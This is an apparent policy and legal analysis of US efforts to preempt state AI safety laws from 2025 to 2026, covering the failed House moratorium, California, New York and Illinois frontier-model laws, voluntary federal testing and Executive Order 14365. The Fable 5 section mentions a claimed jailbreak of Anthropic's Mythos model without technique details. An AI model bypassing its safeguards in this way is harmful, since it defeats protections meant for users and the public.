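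The objection is serious but not conclusive. Lawyers defending the AI ban would have argued that it gave developers a right to operate free of state rules, like airlines' right to set their own fares and routes, which *Murphy* approved. The gambling law was harder to defend this way because it gave private parties no new freedom. The airline comparison is imperfect, however, because the airline clause was part of a statute that dealt with airlines directly, whereas the AI ban accompanied funding for government computers.

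Supporters could also cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access and created no federal tax in its place. That law was much narrower, and Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* reports that some scholars doubt whether even it would survive *Murphy*.

The Senate's funding condition avoided most of this problem because states could, at least formally, refuse the money. Congress cannot make an offer that leaves a state no real choice but to accept, a limit that Epstein Becker Green's *Algorithmic Supremacy* traces to a 2012 ruling on Medicaid. But states in that case stood to lose funds worth more than a tenth of their budgets. Broadband grants are far smaller, so states would have had difficulty proving coercion.

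A law that only required developers to let federal testers examine their models would be easier to defend under *Murphy* than the House ban, because it would regulate private companies. Congress could then present the override of state laws as part of a federal scheme for AI developers. States could still dispute how far the override reached, but they could no longer argue that Congress had regulated only the states.

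### The case for one national rule

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that Congress should set the rules because "AI doesn't understand state borders." Developers sell the same model everywhere, and a customer in one state may use servers in another. Congress's power over interstate commerce clearly allows it to regulate such a market, and most opponents of the moratorium did not dispute that.

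Business groups were more worried about cost. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the National Association of Manufacturers warned of a "fifty-state patchwork" that could stifle innovation, and the National Retail Federation wanted existing laws paused as well as future ones. Start-ups, the "Little Tech" of the title, have the best claim to sympathy because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If each state's law costs a company $200,000 in legal and engineering work, whatever its size, ten laws cost $2 million, which is a fifth of revenue for a firm with $10 million in sales and almost nothing for Microsoft.

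The cost of complying with many state laws depends on how much they differ. If ten states have similar rules of varying strictness, a company that meets the strictest meets them all and pays roughly once. It would pay ten times only if each state required something different. Legislatures can also exempt small firms, and SB 53 and RAISE apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large companies wanted the pause too. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

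INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for internet and telecommunications companies, called a national framework essential to winning an AI race with China. But if rules slow American developers, a strict federal rule would slow them as much as a strict state rule, so the argument supports having few rules more than having a single national set.

Supporters of federal control also say that the federal government has more technical expertise than the states, and access to intelligence about foreign threats. This is a good reason to have federal experts write the rules. But the moratorium would have left that expertise unused, because it gave no federal agency the job of regulating AI.

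State legislators had considered nearly 600 draft AI bills in 45 states by May 2025, according to a Transparency Coalition tally reported by The Markup. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, which is sympathetic to the moratorium, counted nearly 100 laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals waiting. Most bills never become law, so the number of proposals is a better measure of legislators' interest than of companies' obligations.

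Very few of the laws imposed duties on the companies that train models. Cantwell had reason to make her list long, but only three of the six enacted laws listed under AI governance applied to developers or suppliers of AI systems. Two were California disclosure laws, and the third was Colorado's discrimination law. The others applied to businesses using chatbots and to lawyers submitting evidence. When the Senate voted, no state had a law in force on catastrophic risks from frontier models. By the end of the year, California and New York had each enacted one.

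These figures weaken the case for overriding state safety laws specifically. Retailers and manufacturers mostly use AI rather than train it, so they object to rules on hiring, pricing and customer service. Cancelling California's requirements for frontier developers would not help these companies. But developers could reasonably reply that they should not have to wait for fifty different safety laws before asking Congress for one. Tene described industry's concern about an "avalanche" of bills, and states copy one another quickly.

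### Opposition from the states

Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. On June 3, 2025, 260 state lawmakers sent Congress a joint letter, which Law360 cites. Representative Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and State Senator Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, led the letter. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* reported that Tennessee's Republican attorney general and Washington State's Democratic attorney general appeared together at a press briefing.

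They objected mainly that Congress wanted to remove state protections without supplying its own. The National Conference of State Legislatures called the ban an infringement on states' authority in a "rapidly evolving and consequential policy domain", in a letter quoted in IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The ban would have lasted ten years, a very long time in a field where ChatGPT was less than three years old, and legislators would have lost the power to respond to systems that nobody could yet describe.

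State officials were also defending their own powers, and many of the laws they named, such as those on robocalls or faked images, had nothing to do with frontier models. Their opposition is therefore good evidence that a broad moratorium was unpopular, including among Republicans, but weaker evidence of how these officials would react to a narrow federal law that preempted only state rules on the safety of the most capable models.

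### The defence bill and the move towards a federal framework

Supporters tried again that autumn with the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, which makes it attractive to backers of measures that would struggle to pass alone. In November 2025 Trump called for a single federal AI standard, and House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the bill.

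The Byrd rule doesn't apply to the defence bill, so the drafters no longer had to write the ban as a grant condition. But they needed 60 votes in the Senate, which meant winning over some Democrats. House leaders gave up on adding the ban to the bill in early December. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) counts this as the second time in a year that Congress had declined to halt state AI laws. Trump turned to an executive order that month.

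Under a moratorium without a federal standard, the public loses everything the state required and gets no federal requirements in return. The Center for American Progress (2025) distinguishes a moratorium from permanent preemption because a moratorium only pauses state authority. The difference is real, but a pause can become permanent. Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act's moratorium for three years, kept renewing it, and made it permanent in 2016.

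The defeats gave supporters strong reasons to offer a federal rule in exchange for preemption. Blackburn had said Congress should protect people before it blocked the states. Cantwell said after the July vote that Congress could now work on "a new federal framework", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Any bill outside the budget process would need Democratic votes. A federal duty on companies would also answer much of the objection under *Murphy*. Guthrie, who had started the effort, told reporters he would keep working towards preemption.

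A framework need not be strict, however. In September 2025 Cruz published one for AI, and BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) identifies the SANDBOX Act as its first bill. That bill would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from existing federal rules. An access-only testing law would go further, because it would put a new duty on developers. It would let supporters of preemption say that Congress had set a national standard, while requiring little of the companies. Under a broad override, states could still require nothing on any safety question except access.

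## State AI safety laws and voluntary federal testing, 2024–2026

By December 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted safety laws for frontier developers. They mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and none lets officials block a release. California's legislature passed a much stronger bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. An access-only federal law with a broad preemption clause would override all three state laws and any stricter law a state passed later.

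### SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

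The bill contained both a duty of care and a condition on release, but it did not require a license, which a regulator could have withheld to block a release. Instead, the developer judged the risk itself and had 30 days after release to send the state attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. If the attorney general disagreed, the state could sue and seek an injunction, so a judge could presumably have ordered a model off the market.

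If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. After the veto he convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and its recommendations shaped the next bill.

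### The three enacted laws

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a weapon or escaped its developer's control. When they release a new model, large developers must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the results.

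The company decides how strict its framework is. The state can penalise it for breaking its own commitments, making misleading statements or failing to publish, but a company that sets lax thresholds and keeps to them has probably obeyed the law. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether the company's precautions were reasonable.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier draft required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law does not require audits. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be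 Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This is a fair description of the law.

New York's law was similarly softened after the governor signed it. JD Supra's analysis, *From Transparency to Oversight*, described audited safety protocols as a condition of deployment under the December 2025 version. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed that version on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that replaced it with a text close to California's and without an audit requirement.

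As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter than SB 53 in some respects. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a higher penalty for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation.

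Illinois then adopted the audits that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted safety documents. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

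OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the House unanimously, according to the Daily Herald. Their support suggests they thought the bill's requirements were tolerable.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
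| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Annual | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
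| In force | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, in part |

All three enacted laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But they currently define a reportable incident so narrowly that officials would often learn of a disaster only after it had started. For example, if someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

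### How the states accept federal compliance

SB 53 lets developers avoid reporting the same incident under two sets of rules. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. If it breaks that standard, it also violates California law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a developer that chooses this option.

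SB 53 limits the safe harbour provision to incident reporting, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described it as covering the law's standards in general. A developer that used it would still have to publish its framework and risk assessments. New York has nearly the same provision and also requires copies of the federal reports.

Under the engrossed Illinois bill, federal compliance can replace compliance with the whole act, but only if the federal rule addresses catastrophic risk in equivalent ways and requires comparable reporting and independent audits.

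A federal law that only gave testers access to models would not qualify as a substitute for state rules in any of the three states, because it would not require developers to report incidents. Without a preemption clause, developers would have to comply with both the federal law and the state laws. These provisions reasonably address the complaint about duplicate rules, since they let a federal rule replace a state one when it protects the public about as well. A federal ceiling would override state rules even if it protected the public less.

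### Licensing, release conditions and duties of care

Licensing of frontier models remains a proposal in the states. None of the three enacted laws requires official approval before a release, bans a release because of its risk, or creates a general duty of care.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a charge. New York's statement lists the company's owners, offices and contacts, and failing to file it can cost $1,000 a day. Like the federal pesticide law of 1947, New York's RAISE Act requires registration but not approval, so it gives the state no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous.

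SB 53's introductory findings express the hope that developers will take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but nobody can sue a company for failing to do so. Ordinary negligence law is more useful to an injured person, and both the California and New York laws leave existing remedies in place. After the Supreme Court's weedkiller ruling in *Durnell*, a federal AI law that bars additional state "requirements" could also block some negligence lawsuits, even though no state AI statute imposes the duty of care they rely on.

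### What voluntary federal testing provides

CAISI has agreements with major developers to test their models before release. It focuses on national security risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Anthropic has such an agreement. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar reviews in May 2026, according to the techyes news summary *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

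President Trump expanded this voluntary approach on June 2, 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, companies can give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before a wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The order also provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency. Ropes & Gray (2026) described these benchmarks as part of the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment.

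Companies may refuse federal testing under the order. According to Pillsbury (2026), the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that companies can choose when and how to take part, though a company that declines could face criticism if its model later harms national security.

The order therefore doesn't let officials block a release after a bad test result. They can show the developer what they found and ask for a fix or a delay. If the developer refuses, they must allow the release or find another legal power to stop it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used another power against Anthropic.

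### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 Anthropic's most powerful models were Fable 5, which it sold to the public, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected users. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, meaning it had bypassed the model's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to pause the release, and Anthropic declined.

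On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on both models in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic then needed a federal licence to provide them to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered its own foreign employees. To be sure it complied, the company disabled both models for all customers that evening.

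The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

The government then relaxed the controls in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models at the end of the month, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). That was 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models to test before release.

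The federal government can therefore sometimes stop a model without a testing law. Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. If Congress passed an access-only law and left export controls unchanged, officials who found a dangerous model could do more than report it. A ban on state AI laws would not remove this power, because export controls are federal law.

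This power is a poor substitute for a safety rule, though. The order restricted access by foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic shut the models off for everyone "rather than carving out a subset of users", as Steptoe put it. A developer that could reliably check its customers' citizenship might have kept selling to Americans. The power also depends on an administration wanting to use it, whereas California's attorney general could have acted under SB 1047 without the administration's support. But Lutnick needed only to send a letter, while the attorney general would have had to convince a judge that the risk was unreasonable.

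The episode also shows the limits of testing before release. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the administration acted only after another company reported a problem. After one developer lost its best products for 19 days, other companies may find it harder to refuse a "voluntary" review.

### How one state's law reaches the whole country

Illinois has less than 4% of the American population, but its audit requirement will probably produce information for everyone, because a developer that hires an auditor to satisfy Illinois must publish the findings on its website. Developers must also publish the safety frameworks that California requires on their websites.

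Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else. New York's law applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, so developers could not escape it just by moving their servers elsewhere. Leaving California would be particularly hard because, according to Newsom's veto message, 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are there.

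Vermont's food-labelling law and California's refrigerator standards also affected products sold in other states. Companies have even more economic reason to apply a safety framework nationwide, since publishing it to the rest of the country costs nothing extra.

State laws also spread because legislatures copy them. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a model for policy "beyond our borders", in a statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Illinois borrowed from both.

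Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three state laws are. Levi and colleagues call them a patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized". The second description is more accurate for now, because the laws share the same computing and revenue thresholds and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. A company that reports every incident to all three states within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency, meets all their deadlines, though it still has to file separate paperwork. The laws may also diverge, because New York's new office could add requirements that the other states lack.

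The national effect is weaker for information that companies send only to officials. All three states keep individual incident reports out of public records, though anonymised annual summaries will be public. An official in Ohio would therefore learn of an individual incident only if another government shared the report.

If Congress overrode these laws, people in the other 47 states would lose most of the protection that Californians would lose, even though their own legislatures never voted for it. Developers could still publish safety frameworks voluntarily, as the major ones did before SB 53. But California's legislature found that not all developers were voluntarily providing consistent and sufficient information, and gave this as a reason for requiring disclosure.

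## Executive action against state AI laws, December 2025 to December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, days after House leaders gave up on putting preemption into the defence bill. The order told federal agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws. A year later, the agencies had not succeeded in overriding any of those laws and had missed several of the order's deadlines. Colorado's own legislature repealed the one state law the order criticised by name.

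### Why the order preempts nothing itself

An executive order cannot override state law because it is an instruction from the President to the officials who work under him. A federal regulation can, but only if Congress authorised an agency to make it. The bank regulator that displaced Georgia's mortgage law in 2004 relied on a banking statute, but no agency has a comparable statute on AI developers. The order's text in the Federal Register (2025) accordingly does not declare any state law void, and its last section requires officials to act "consistent with applicable law".

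According to the order, fifty sets of state rules are hard on companies, especially start-ups; some laws, such as Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination, push developers to build ideological bias into their models; and some states regulate conduct outside their borders. The order directs officials to act against state laws that conflict with a federal policy of sustaining American dominance through a "minimally burdensome" framework. Conflict with a policy does not make a state law illegal, so officials still have to identify a law that the state has violated.

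A draft that leaked in November 2025 was harsher. According to Bullock, it attacked California's SB 53 by name, dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion", and blamed the state laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The signed version kept the criticism of Colorado and dropped the rest. Bullock thought this lowered the chance of federal action against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". But the order's operative provisions hardly changed, so the deletions gave California no legal protection.

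The White House also promised that its recommendation to Congress would leave state child safety laws alone. The promise covers only that recommendation, so the Justice Department could still sue over a child safety law, and agencies could still withhold grants because of one.

| Instrument | Deadline | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
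| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline; probably still unpublished in September |
| Broadband grant condition | March 11, 2026 | Not issued by September 29 |
| Conditions on other grants | None | Left to each agency |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed in July; no final version known |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | No deadline until Commerce publishes |
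| Recommendation to Congress | None | Published in March |

### The task force and the dormant Commerce Clause

The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department referred S&P Global Market Intelligence to a January 9, 2026 memo that established the task force. The order suggests challenging state laws on the grounds that they violate the Commerce Clause or are preempted by existing federal regulations. It also allows challenges to laws that are "otherwise unlawful" in the Attorney General's judgment.

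The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that this also limits what states may do, even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly stops states from favouring their own businesses over out-of-state competitors. State AI safety laws generally don't do that, since they apply to developers wherever they are based. Challengers therefore have to argue that these laws burden interstate commerce too heavily even though they treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike.

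That argument rests on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower that packed its cantaloupes across the border in California to pack them in Arizona. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower. It said that an even-handed law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce is valid unless its burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The Court found that improving the reputation of Arizona's melons did not justify making the company build a packing plant there.

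The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz applied this test to AI in September 2025. It argued that laws such as New York's RAISE Act impose large costs on a national market and are unlikely to make anyone much safer.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes the argument much harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork, wherever it was produced, from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers bore most of the cost. The Supreme Court still rejected the farmers' challenge by five votes to four. Justice Gorsuch wrote that such policy choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives".

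All nine justices in *Ross* also rejected a general rule against state laws that affect conduct elsewhere, which answers most of the order's third complaint. Bullock concludes that the best-known state AI safety laws would probably survive. He is probably right, though *Ross* did not abolish the *Pike* test. Six justices, in separate opinions, kept the test for laws that do not discriminate, and four of them would have let the farmers try to prove their case under it.

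A developer would still have trouble using *Pike* against SB 53. The law's burden is small because it mostly makes companies publish the kind of safety plans that major developers already wrote. The Court in *Pike* also distinguished Arizona's melon rule from safety legislation, an area where courts have long accepted local regulation. A law that let one state delay a national release would be easier to challenge, since it would burden customers elsewhere far more.

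The task force's other named ground is conflict with existing federal regulations, but very few of those regulations address AI. Bullock adds that any company facing a costly state law that conflicts with federal regulations could sue on its own, and in December 2025 he knew of no such suit against the most prominent laws.

### The Commerce Department's list

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation listing onerous state laws and identifying which of them to refer to the task force. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The first category was aimed at Colorado, and the second could include the frontier safety laws of California and New York, which consist largely of disclosure requirements.

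Republicans in Congress took an interest in the list's contents. A letter published by the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, warned the department that burdensome state rules could cause the country to lose its lead over China. The letter also acknowledged that generally applicable laws already protect consumers from many AI risks.

The list would have no legal force. It would guide the task force in choosing which states to sue and other agencies in choosing which states' grants to question, but a judge would not have to defer to the department's opinion that a law was onerous. The First Amendment theory also looks weak against a law that requires a company to publish its own plan, though it would be stronger against one that made a developer take a side on a disputed question.

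Accounts conflict on whether the department published the list. AI Law Wiki's *News March 11 2026* (2026) says it did so on March 11, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued its AI policy statement the same day. The second claim is wrong, because the FTC's announcement shows that it was still collecting comments on a proposed statement in July. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that agencies had neither completed nor announced three items due on March 11, including the Commerce evaluation.

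Axios is the better source, and the Commerce Department's conduct supports its account. On March 6, the department's telecommunications bureau said it needed more time to decide which states might lose broadband money, a decision that depended on the list. It still had not published that decision in late September. Commerce could have finished the list and held back the broadband decision, but it more likely had published neither.

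### Broadband money and other grants

Bullock thought the order's grant conditions were the part most likely to change what states do. The BEAD broadband programme had about $21 billion left over after the administration cut the cost of its construction plans in 2025. States had hoped to spend this "non-deployment" money on things like training, mapping and help with internet bills. The order directed Commerce to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for this money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

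Under the 2025 budget bill, Congress itself would have put a similar condition on broadband money. This time the administration acted alone, using money that Congress had already divided among the states by formula. A state could argue that the statute gives Commerce no power to withhold its share over an unrelated policy. It could also argue that the condition violates constitutional limits on federal spending, which require some connection between a grant and its conditions.

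The order bases that connection on the claim that fragmented AI rules threaten broadband construction. This is a poor argument, because a law that makes Anthropic publish a safety plan has no effect on whether a contractor can lay cable in rural Illinois.

States had some recent success with these arguments. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Department of Transportation's attempt to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary, and violated the Constitution's limits on spending. But the broadband statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual rule against arbitrary agency action, and in suits brought under the statute, courts can overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to persuade a judge that their claims fell outside those provisions.

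No state has had to try, because the condition never took effect. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported the first delay five days before the deadline. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators to expect a plan within two months, and in June the head of the NTIA promised guidance "this summer".

In September, the bureau instead announced a new round of construction grants for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). It left other uses of the money to later guidance, and *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that this guidance was not imminent. By September 29, six senators from both parties were demanding answers about the broadband funds, and the notice on AI laws had still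 not appeared, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).

The delay held up the money for every state, including those with no AI laws. Two of the six senators were Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. It is hard for the administration to keep threatening to withhold money from particular states when its own allies' states are also waiting for theirs.

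California's broadband grant shows how such a dispute might go. Advocacy groups had urged the state to refuse the $1.4 billion because they feared the terms would override state regulations. Neenan (2026) reported on November 3, in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, that the state took the money but said it still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality and phone service. The first stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic, and the second make phone companies serve everyone in their area. Two days later, Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* that a letter from the state's utility regulator had not changed the federal agency's position. The link between a broadband grant and a condition on telecommunications rules is much closer than the link would be for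 a condition on AI laws.

The order also directed every agency to consider putting AI conditions on its discretionary grants, those where officials have some choice over who gets the money. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary, so the amount at risk is potentially more than ten times the leftover broadband money. Agencies could lawfully withhold only some of it, depending on the wording of each grant statute.

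A state that already had an AI law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce that law while the grant lasted. The law would stay on the books but go unenforced, even though no court had ruled against it.

### The two commissions

The order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This is the closest the executive branch has come to proposing a weak federal standard that limits what states may require. Developers would have to give the federal government some information, but federal officials would gain no power over model releases, and stricter state reporting rules such as those in SB 53 and RAISE could be preempted.

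The FCC regulates telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had said the agency was examining whether its statute covered AI. Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, studied the question and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Courts have also become less willing to let agencies claim large new powers under old statutes. Under the order, the FCC's 90 days began only when Commerce published its list, so the FCC had no deadline until then.

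The FTC went further on July 1, 2026, when it voted 2–0 to propose a policy statement on AI accuracy. It took comments until July 31. The commission enforces a general federal ban on deceptive business practices. It reasoned that AI companies lead their users to expect answers that are as accurate as the technology allows, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers its model towards some other aim, such as an ideological one. In the commission's view, a state law that requires this deception conflicts with federal law and is "impliedly preempted" to the extent of the conflict.

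The last step is the weak one, because the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them what its model is designed to do. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the disclosures would have to be clear, conspicuous and repeated. But a company that made them could obey both the state and the FTC, so the two laws would not conflict in the strict sense.

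Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the best reply. The FTC could argue that a state law is an obstacle to federal policy even if it never requires deception, because it presses developers to alter outputs in ways that are difficult to disclose fully. A court might accept this argument against an extreme law. But it would greatly extend the use of a ban on deception that, as far as Bullock could tell, the FTC had never used to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

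EFF (2026), a digital rights group, commented that the FTC cannot displace state laws when Congress has not done so, and that the proposal would make the commission a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, was more sympathetic. He agreed that consumers deserve to know when a model pursues aims they would not expect, but thought other parts of the proposal departed far from the commission's usual method of analysis.

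Even a final statement would only express the FTC's view. The Supreme Court gave no weight to a similar announcement about drug labels in *Wyeth v. Levine*. The theory also hardly applies to frontier safety laws, which do not prescribe a model's answers.

### The March 2026 framework

The order's last instrument was a recommendation that Congress enact a national framework preempting conflicting state laws. Of the order's instruments, this one has the soundest legal theory, because Congress clearly can preempt state AI laws, but it has no effect until Congress enacts the framework.

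The White House published its framework in March 2026. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, responded by March 20, accusing the framework of protecting AI companies instead of people. The order had already barred the recommendation from proposing to override state laws on child safety, data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or a state's own use of AI. The White House could add other exemptions, but the order did not require one for laws on catastrophic risk. Officials could therefore ask Congress to override SB 53 while offering only a "minimally burdensome" federal rule in exchange.

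Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, described federal legislation as stalled in June. Trump's order that month on voluntary model reviews could not substitute for legislation, since it too was only an executive order.

### xAI's lawsuits and Colorado's retreat

The challenge that came closest to the order's aims began in April 2026, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the state's AI Act, SB 24-205. The act, due to take effect on June 30, required developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to keep extensive records of their efforts.

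The federal government intervened in *X.AI v. Weiser* on xAI's side, arguing that Colorado's act violated equal protection. The Fourteenth Amendment restricts state measures that make people's treatment depend on race or sex. Critics of laws like Colorado's say that a company afraid of liability for unequal outcomes will adjust its decisions by race or sex to make the outcomes look even. Colorado could point out that its act covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact, meaning those that another law already prohibited.

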